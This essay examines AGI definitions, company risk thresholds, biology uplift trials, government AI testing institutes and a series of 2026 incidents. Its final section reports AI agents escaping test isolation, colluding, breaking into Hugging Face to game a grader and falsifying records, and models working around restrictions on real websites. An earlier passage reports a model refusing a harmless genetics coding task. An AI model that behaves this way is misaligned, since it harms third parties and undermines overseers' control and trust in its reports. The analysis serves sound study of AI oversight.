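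Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a more measurable definition in 2025 with a large group of co-authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. In *A Definition of AGI*, they define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow a list of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence testing and give each of ten abilities a tenth of the marks:

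AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, with each s between 0 and 10%

The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, because it did not keep learning from experience as a person does. A model with zero for storing long-term memories and full marks for everything else would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this score would be misleading, because the system would in effect have amnesia.

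Legg's standard is lower. He uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Frontier Voices describes it as a system that no longer fails in ways that would be surprising in a person. On single tries at Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than the few people who were tested. But the models' mistakes were mostly on visual questions, which people found easiest, and Legg has such surprising failures in mind. An exam also cannot show whether a model could learn a job over several months.

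| Definition | Is GPT-6.2 Astra AGI? | Whom it would have favoured under the old clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No if physical work counts; arguable if it does not | OpenAI, which was the judge |
| Reported profit test | Not shown | Microsoft, because the threshold is so high |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, if it cannot store lasting memories | Microsoft, because one weak ability is enough for a no |
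| Legg's minimal AGI | Close, but probably not yet | OpenAI, because the threshold is lowest |

The definition also matters for OpenAI's promise in the charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. His estimate does not trigger the promise, because minimal AGI is not AGI as the charter defines it and his odds are not for Google DeepMind alone.

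### Two forecasts from one company

Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis forecast in October 2026 that AGI would arrive within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine. The forecast is similar to Legg's but concerns a more demanding kind of system. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. To pass, an AI trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

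Legg's nearest equivalent is "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In the earlier interview, he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between about 2030 and 2033, at least a year later than Hassabis expects. Existing systems also fit Legg's scale rather badly. Models have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which looks like full AGI, but they still make mistakes that would disqualify them from minimal AGI.

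Both men help run the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI. Its launch essay says current systems fail at some basic tasks but adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". In the same month, Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI achieved, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

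### The argument that AGI is "deep hype"

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AGI's vagueness makes it useful to its promoters. Ordinary hype concerns a product that people expect soon, and it ends in disappointment if the product is poor. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI's promoters avoid this by promising to transform civilisation at no definite time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can attract money and attention for much longer.

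He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined things that are presented with the authority of science and are much easier to produce than facts. Venture capitalists benefit because they buy shares in unprofitable companies, and those shares gain value if expectations rise. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. He also criticizes the promise on political grounds, saying it makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's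 future.

This is a good explanation of how a promise can persist after missed dates. It works less well for the contract, because an undefined goal helps a company that is raising money but becomes a liability when a payment depends on reaching the goal. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and the two companies spent years narrowing the term before they dropped it.

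The predicted dates for AGI are also a problem. Belsunces Gonçalves describes an "ever-receding technological horizon" and suggests that forecasts often shift with funding and competition. Legg has kept 2028 as his even-odds date since around 2010, although AI's fortunes have changed several times. Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030, then moved the date forward sixteen months later. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most groups had expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he was partly assessing his own forecast. Accurate forecasts about the next 18 months also do not show that AGI will follow.

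It is hard to say what evidence would count against deep hype. Belsunces Gonçalves treats both Altman's promises of abundance and his remark that the world will mostly carry on as before as part of the pattern, and warnings of extinction fit it too. He also places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing held that May. The error is minor, but his argument depends partly on which statements prompted which reactions.

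Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attacks the fears more directly. He sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would define domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses Bostrom's argument that control over resources is a means to almost any goal, and not necessarily the ultimate purpose. Grba has a stronger objection, which is that Bostrom does not explain how a superintelligence would emerge.

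### AGI as the field's guiding goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that research needs goals but argue that AGI is a bad one. Their 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, identifies six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Researchers think they agree because they use the same word, and they test poorly defined claims, which produces bad science. They treat value choices as technical matters. They adopt goals because of luck and incentives rather than merit, a "goal lottery" like Hooker's hardware lottery. They put off deciding what a system is for by saying that it will be general, and they leave out people and disciplines with other aims.

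Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want a wider range of people to choose several specific goals to pursue at once. The history of benchmarks partly supports this. Speech recognition improved after DARPA set aside large ambitions and measured progress by counting wrong words. Protein structure prediction also had a precise target, but DeepMind, the company that met it, had recruited staff and raised money to build general intelligence.

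Language models had a similar history. Google's researchers designed the transformer in 2017 with machine translation as its main test, the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for. OpenAI then used the design to train models on text of every kind, at growing expense. Few customers were asking for such models, but the pursuit of AGI gave OpenAI a reason to build them. A vague goal can therefore organise real progress by determining who joins and what they are willing to pay for, provided that they have more exact measures of whether a particular system works. However, they cannot use the goal of AGI to decide when to stop.

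Their complaint about values still holds despite this reply. The charter's definition implies systems that replace most paid work, and a field could make rapid progress towards such systems even if most people did not want them.

### Three visions of AI risk

STS scholars call a widely shared picture of the future a sociotechnical imaginary. Jasanoff's definition covers visions of desirable futures that groups hold collectively, institutions stabilise and people perform in public, and other scholars have extended the idea to feared futures. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), compare three of them, using one text for each:

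- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen
- the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded

They compared the texts on four points: the future each describes, its expected winners and losers, its view of science and technology, and how much control it attributes to people. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR disagree about which danger matters. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity and wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development. Andreessen expects abundance, fears stagnation, and regards regulators and pessimists as the main obstacle. DAIR fears the people who already hold power and wants technology that communities help to design and are free to refuse.

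Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives present the path of technology as predetermined, which narrows the choices open to governments. Their own readings don't fully support this. MIRI calls for a halt, which it would have no reason to do if it thought a halt was impossible, and by their account DAIR imagines AI as something people can reshape or reject. As they acknowledge, one text also cannot represent a whole movement. Andreessen, for example, was writing for himself.

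A comparison of manifestos also cannot show that the visions influenced any law. The studies it cites are more useful for that. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that different groups framed the problem in conflicting ways. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) found that Chinese, American, French and German policy documents all described AI as inevitable and disruptive, though the four countries had different plans for it. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a lock-in, in which investments must produce returns and promises must be kept. This resembles a self-fulfilling forecast made by governments.

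Companies now also commission visions of a future with AGI. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute, the Cambridge academic Stephen Cave (2026) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough and that people must decide what changes they want from AGI. He proposes a utopianism of humility and hope. The institute says that its essays do not represent Google's official view. Even so, a company that expects to build AGI soon is paying for the forum where people discuss what AGI should be for. An essay arguing that nobody should build AGI would be a better test of the institute's independence.

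### What the label leaves open

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called AGI "purely a marketing term" in 2024, in a passage that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes. It may well have been right about how companies used the word, but the way companies market AI doesn't show what the technology can do. A drug company can exaggerate the benefits of a drug that works, and patients find out whether it works from trials rather than from the advertisements.

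The abilities of AI systems can be checked in the same way. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old school student solved combinatorial conjectures in November 2026 with an AI system she ran from her laptop. Those results do not depend on whether OpenAI uses the term AGI or whether Microsoft agrees that AGI has arrived. Someone worried about a particular danger, such as a model copying itself to other computers, needs evidence about whether the model can do that. Neither a score of zero for hearing nor a pass on Hassabis's Einstein Test would show whether it can.

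## Company risk thresholds and government testing institutes

In 2023 AI companies began to publish risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they said they would add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first policy based on such thresholds that September, with help from the group now called METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies by the following May. The policies cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Biological weapons are the best example of how a worry about AI leads to a measurement, because researchers have tested that worry in a real laboratory.

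### From a threat to a threshold

Very few people have both the wish to start an epidemic and the skill to do it. The worry is that AI could supply the skill. As a rough sum,

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Testers focus on the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and call any increase due to AI "uplift". For a given number of attempts, doubling this chance doubles the expected number of successful attacks, however small the chance was at first. The number of attempts could also rise if people come to believe that AI will help them, but tests of a model's abilities do not measure this.

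To turn this worry into a threshold, a company has to specify who the attacker is and what kind of weapon they want. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns experts who want novel weapons.

Anthropic writes and interprets its own CB-2 threshold, and can revise it within months. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that the threshold used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy instead required that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it looks more like a higher bar, since a model could speed up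 a team a good deal without replacing any of its specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy's recent changes, and by September the company was also considering whether a model could meaningfully accelerate experts.

### Tests that stand in for a weapon

Testers can't responsibly ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use substitute tasks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers several, including virology questions, longer written tasks and sessions in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model.

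In one of these tests, two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven companies the institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had run a trial of this kind.

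A test like this can overstate the danger, because someone who writes a convincing plan may be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. It can also understate the danger if participants use the model badly. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave significant help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. This rule is cautious because doubt alone triggers the safeguards, so their use does not necessarily mean that a model has been shown to be dangerous.

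### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more realistic test. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled parts of the work of producing a virus but used non-hazardous materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

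Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was how many people would complete three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |

The group with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse on the main measure, the completion rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. An improvement of 6.9 points would mean that AI about doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%.

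A rough calculation shows how large an effect the trial could have detected. If the true completion rates are p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₀(1 − p₀)/76 + p₁(1 − p₁)/77 )

A one-sided test like the one Hong and colleagues used has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true difference is about 2.5 standard errors. If p₀ is 6.6%, p₁ has to be about 20%, which makes the difference 13.4 points and the standard error 5.4. That means about 15 of the 77 people with AI finishing, but only four did. The trial would therefore probably have detected a tripling of the completion rate and missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues similarly estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

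The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The trial is good evidence against gaps this wide between the two groups, at least for mid-2025 models and for novices with four hours of training in how to use them. It can't show that the models gave no help, and a doubling of the completion rate would matter a great deal to anyone setting a threshold.

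Some other results favour AI. People who had it got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

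Models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, so the trial is also a reason for caution about relying on such tests. But the models used in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, partly funded the trial. It had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers published their analysis code.

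### Judging Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not reached CB-2, which is a much higher threshold. The two judgments therefore don't mean that Opus 5.5 was the more dangerous model.

Further tests for CB-1 now make little difference, since Anthropic already applies the safeguards. It is harder to judge whether models have reached CB-2. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Fable 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 placed that model above CB-1 and below CB-2. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about that model, "with some uncertainty".

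One reason for the uncertainty is that many of the tests have become too easy for the models. *Section 2*, from a set of online notes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got the maximum score on many of them, so Anthropic had to rely more on judgement. The notes add that the policy version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. This is more sensible than treating a full score as informative, but harder for outsiders to check.

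Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He had supported the release of an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*, but wrote that the way Anthropic reached such decisions "is breaking down".

The time that testing takes supports his doubt. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial for eight weeks and published the results six months later. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after the system card for Mythos 5.1. A company that ran such a trial on each model would probably have replaced the model before it had the results. Written tests are fast enough, but Hong's trial gives reason to doubt how well they predict what people can do in a laboratory.

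### Releasing a model or holding it back

A company can still sell a model that reaches a risk threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June, Fable's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

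The safeguards also stopped harmless work. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable to help rewrite a widely used program for analysing genetic data in another programming language. Fable immediately flagged the request as a safety concern and offered to pass it to an older model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August Anthropic had cut its biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred work in virology and toxicology. Anthropic made the change to reduce false alarms, so it is not evidence that the danger had shrunk.

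Sometimes fear of a capability affects the model itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was weaker than the Mythos models on biological threats and cyberattacks partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. A test of Opus 5 therefore measures the company's caution as well as what its methods could produce. Concern about a capability helped determine how much of it the model had, which is close to what Jasanoff means by co-production and doesn't fit the linear account well.

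The most dramatic decisions to hold models back did not follow from the biology thresholds. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its skill at cyberattacks, though the company's policy did not require this, according to *Section 1*, from the same set of notes. In June, the American government put export controls on Fable and Mythos three days after their release. Patro explains that Anthropic withdrew both models because it could no longer serve non-US citizens, including those it employed, and could not check every user's citizenship. It restored access after a couple of weeks of negotiation.

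### The British and American institutes

Governments began testing models themselves in 2023. Britain set up a taskforce that summer with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at a summit on the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute of the same name that week. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for measurement standards, and initially received $10 million. Neither institute could forbid a release, so both relied on companies for access to models.

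The British and American institutes both changed their names in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start, so the practical change may have been smaller than the new name suggests.

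The American change went further. On 3 June the Commerce Department announced that its institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it called "pro-innovation, pro-science". The centre would focus on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would assess AI from rival countries. That September it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their skill, their security and how often they repeated narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

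Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, connect the American change to a wider White House programme. Its AI plan of July 2025 called for evaluations to ensure that AI protected free speech and "American values", and an executive order that month sought to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. They note that testing remained central to both institutes under their new names.

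This is the clearest evidence so far that governments help choose which risks become visible. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in Britain, and Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden in the United States, but nobody had shown in early 2025 that biased AI did less harm than before or that Chinese propaganda in chatbots had suddenly become dangerous. If an institute stops measuring a harm, officials have fewer figures about it to argue over, even when the harm continues.

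Weapons and cyberattacks, however, stayed on the list under four governments that disagreed about much else. Perhaps the evidence for these dangers persuaded all of them. Security agencies also keep their influence when governments change, and they may have kept these topics on the list. The list alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The renaming also does not show that ministers changed any test results, which would be much more serious than choosing what to test.

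### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure has influenced the argument about AI policy without belonging to any government. In March 2025 it proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Its researchers timed people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds to many hours. They then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as

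P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For the best model of early 2025, h was about an hour and k was close to 1. With those values, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one.

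A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for an hour, or that it spends an hour on a task. The measure also covers only tasks with a clear goal and a way to score the answer.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster towards the end of that period. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. A model would reach that horizon in the middle of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, and in the summer of 2027 if each took four.

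METR's estimates rose with later models and became much less precise. In November 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to over 20. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98, and warned that few of its tasks were still hard enough to test the model. If the horizon had been one hour a year earlier, that range implies a doubling time between about 1.8 and 4.6 months. Progress had been faster than the old seven-month trend, but METR could no longer use these tasks to measure how much faster. METR has continued to assess new models, and Mowshowitz's review of Mythos 5.2 includes a section on METR's report.

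The measure spread because people who have never heard of a benchmark still understand hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, used the trend to forecast when AI could take over AI research. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said the following month that he had read it. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads for a large group of governments, has also cited the trend. People have used this measurement of software tasks as evidence in arguments about jobs, regulation and human extinction, which also depend on many other things.

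METR has published evidence that complicates its own measure. In a randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had sped them up. Those tools are now old, and newer ones may well speed programmers up. But in both this trial and the biology trial, a model's score on tasks it did alone was a poor guide to how much it helped a person.

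### Whose judgement is in a test?

Abdu and Jacobs, information scholars at the University of Michigan, argue in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that AI companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were technical standards, like those for medical devices. A standards body brings together manufacturers, users and regulators to agree on what a product must do, and evaluators then check whether it does. In AI, the test often comes first and is used in place of that agreement. The company that wrote the test then looks like an expert on whatever the test is supposed to measure, whether bias, child safety or epidemics.

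Their argument fits CB-2 well. Deciding how much help is too much means deciding how much risk strangers should bear in exchange for a useful product, and Anthropic decided that without asking them. The argument is less persuasive about measurement itself. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed public funding. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation. His testimony may have helped delay it, but what he said was true, and regulators would have needed better tests no matter who asked for them.

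Another reply is that a poor measure is better than none if people can challenge it. Without thresholds, Anthropic would still have released models, but critics would have had no wording to compare, as they did when it revised CB-2. Because Hong and colleagues published their counts, anyone can work out which effects their trial was too small to detect. Abdu and Jacobs accept part of this, writing that "governance by evaluation is not the problem", but they want standards agreed before the tests, with a say for the people AI affects.

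Outsiders are least able to check a company's tests for the most dangerous abilities. A company cannot publish everything about its tests for novel weapons, because the details might help someone build one, so outsiders have to trust part of its conclusion. A government institute whose staff have security clearance could check the details in private, but ministers would still decide whether it did.

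## The incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models for dangerous abilities by measuring how well they could attack software. The test used AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. By December, OpenAI had paused training twice, a resignation from Anthropic had become international news, California had sued OpenAI, and Congress had three bills to consider. The people involved mostly agreed about what had happened but not about what it meant, so these months are a good case for studying how far evidence limits interpretation.

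### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

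Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They believed that an automated grader would read the records of their work to see whether they had cheated, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's own investigation, which described the attack as an attempt to get the answers to the test.

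The direct harm was limited. The agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

### August to December

On 7 August OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattack skill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company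 in public.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

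That weekend Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

OpenAI's second pause became public later in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and says it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. If those dates are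 right, the disclosure did not cause the pause.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case that Fortune described, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to notice and tell the police.

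California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Eight days later Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

### Capability or testing?

On a linear account of these months, models became good enough at attacking software to do harm, harm followed, and institutions reacted. The spread of the incidents across developers supports this account. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar behaviour in their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models of 2023 could not have organised anything like the July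 attack, no matter how badly they were tested.

A sociotechnical account, which treats the machines and the organisations around them as one system, starts with OpenAI's choices. OpenAI ran capable models without the safeguards it puts on its products, gave some of them impossible tasks and rewarded them for passing. Its monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models could use tools. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

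OpenAI also chose how many agents to run. Suppose that each agent has one chance in 10,000 of starting something like July's message exchange. This figure is invented, but the effect of scale is not. The chance that at least one of n agents will do it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

For 100 agents this is about 1%, and for 20,000 it is about 86%. A model can therefore look safe in a small trial and cause an incident in a large one without having changed. The formula assumes that agents act independently. In July they did so only until they found one another, after which one agent's bad idea could spread to hundreds.

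The Philadelphia tip fits the linear account poorly, because Haiku 4.5 was a small and fairly old model. The tip required unsupervised access to a real website, but no remarkable skill. OpenAI's second pause is harder for the other side to explain, because a research model got onto the internet in September even though the company had tightened its tests in August. Either the new safeguards were incomplete, or better models will keep finding gaps in whatever safeguards a company has.

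The two accounts disagree most about why the agents cheated so persistently. If OpenAI's training rewarded cheating, it in effect taught the agents to cheat, and changing the training might stop it. Changing one company's training will help less if any sufficiently capable model that pursues a score behaves this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine this question after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and how they reasoned, but did not examine the training that produced them.

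My list of OpenAI's choices would look different if the attack had never happened, because every large test has flaws that nobody records when the test goes well.

### The Challenger comparison

The sociologist Diane Vaughan dealt with this problem of hindsight in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Vaughan found from the documents that hardly anyone had broken a rule, although the usual explanation was that managers had knowingly taken a risk to keep to a schedule. Engineers first saw damage to the seals in 1981, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The flights continued, and each safe return made further damage look normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch,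 some engineers argued against flying in the cold, but the managers overruled them because their evidence did not meet the standards that both groups normally used.

Parts of this resemble OpenAI in 2026. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the July attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment. According to Xinhua, it also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. A company that has dozens of such incidents without serious harm could easily come to regard them as routine.

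But Vaughan's theory applies only if the signs were "ignored" rather than "missed". NASA's engineers examined the damaged seals and gave reasons for accepting them. If OpenAI's staff never saw the signs, they had nothing to normalise, and the remedy is better monitoring rather than a different attitude to risk. NASA also came to accept the damage over about five years, while OpenAI's models changed within months, leaving less time for any habit to form. Unlike rubber seals, AI agents can also hide evidence of problems. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated.

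Vaughan also had a large public archive to work from, because a presidential commission had investigated the accident. METR's investigators relied on access that OpenAI granted, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they kept in mind that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

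After the Challenger disaster, NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and its second lasted eleven days, though some of its work stopped for longer. In September the company said that it expected to "hit pause" again. Frequent pauses could mean that its safeguards work, or that it now treats losing control of a model as an ordinary reason to stop for a week. Vaughan's study suggests that one way to tell is to check whether the incidents OpenAI tolerates without pausing become more serious over time.

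### How each side read the events

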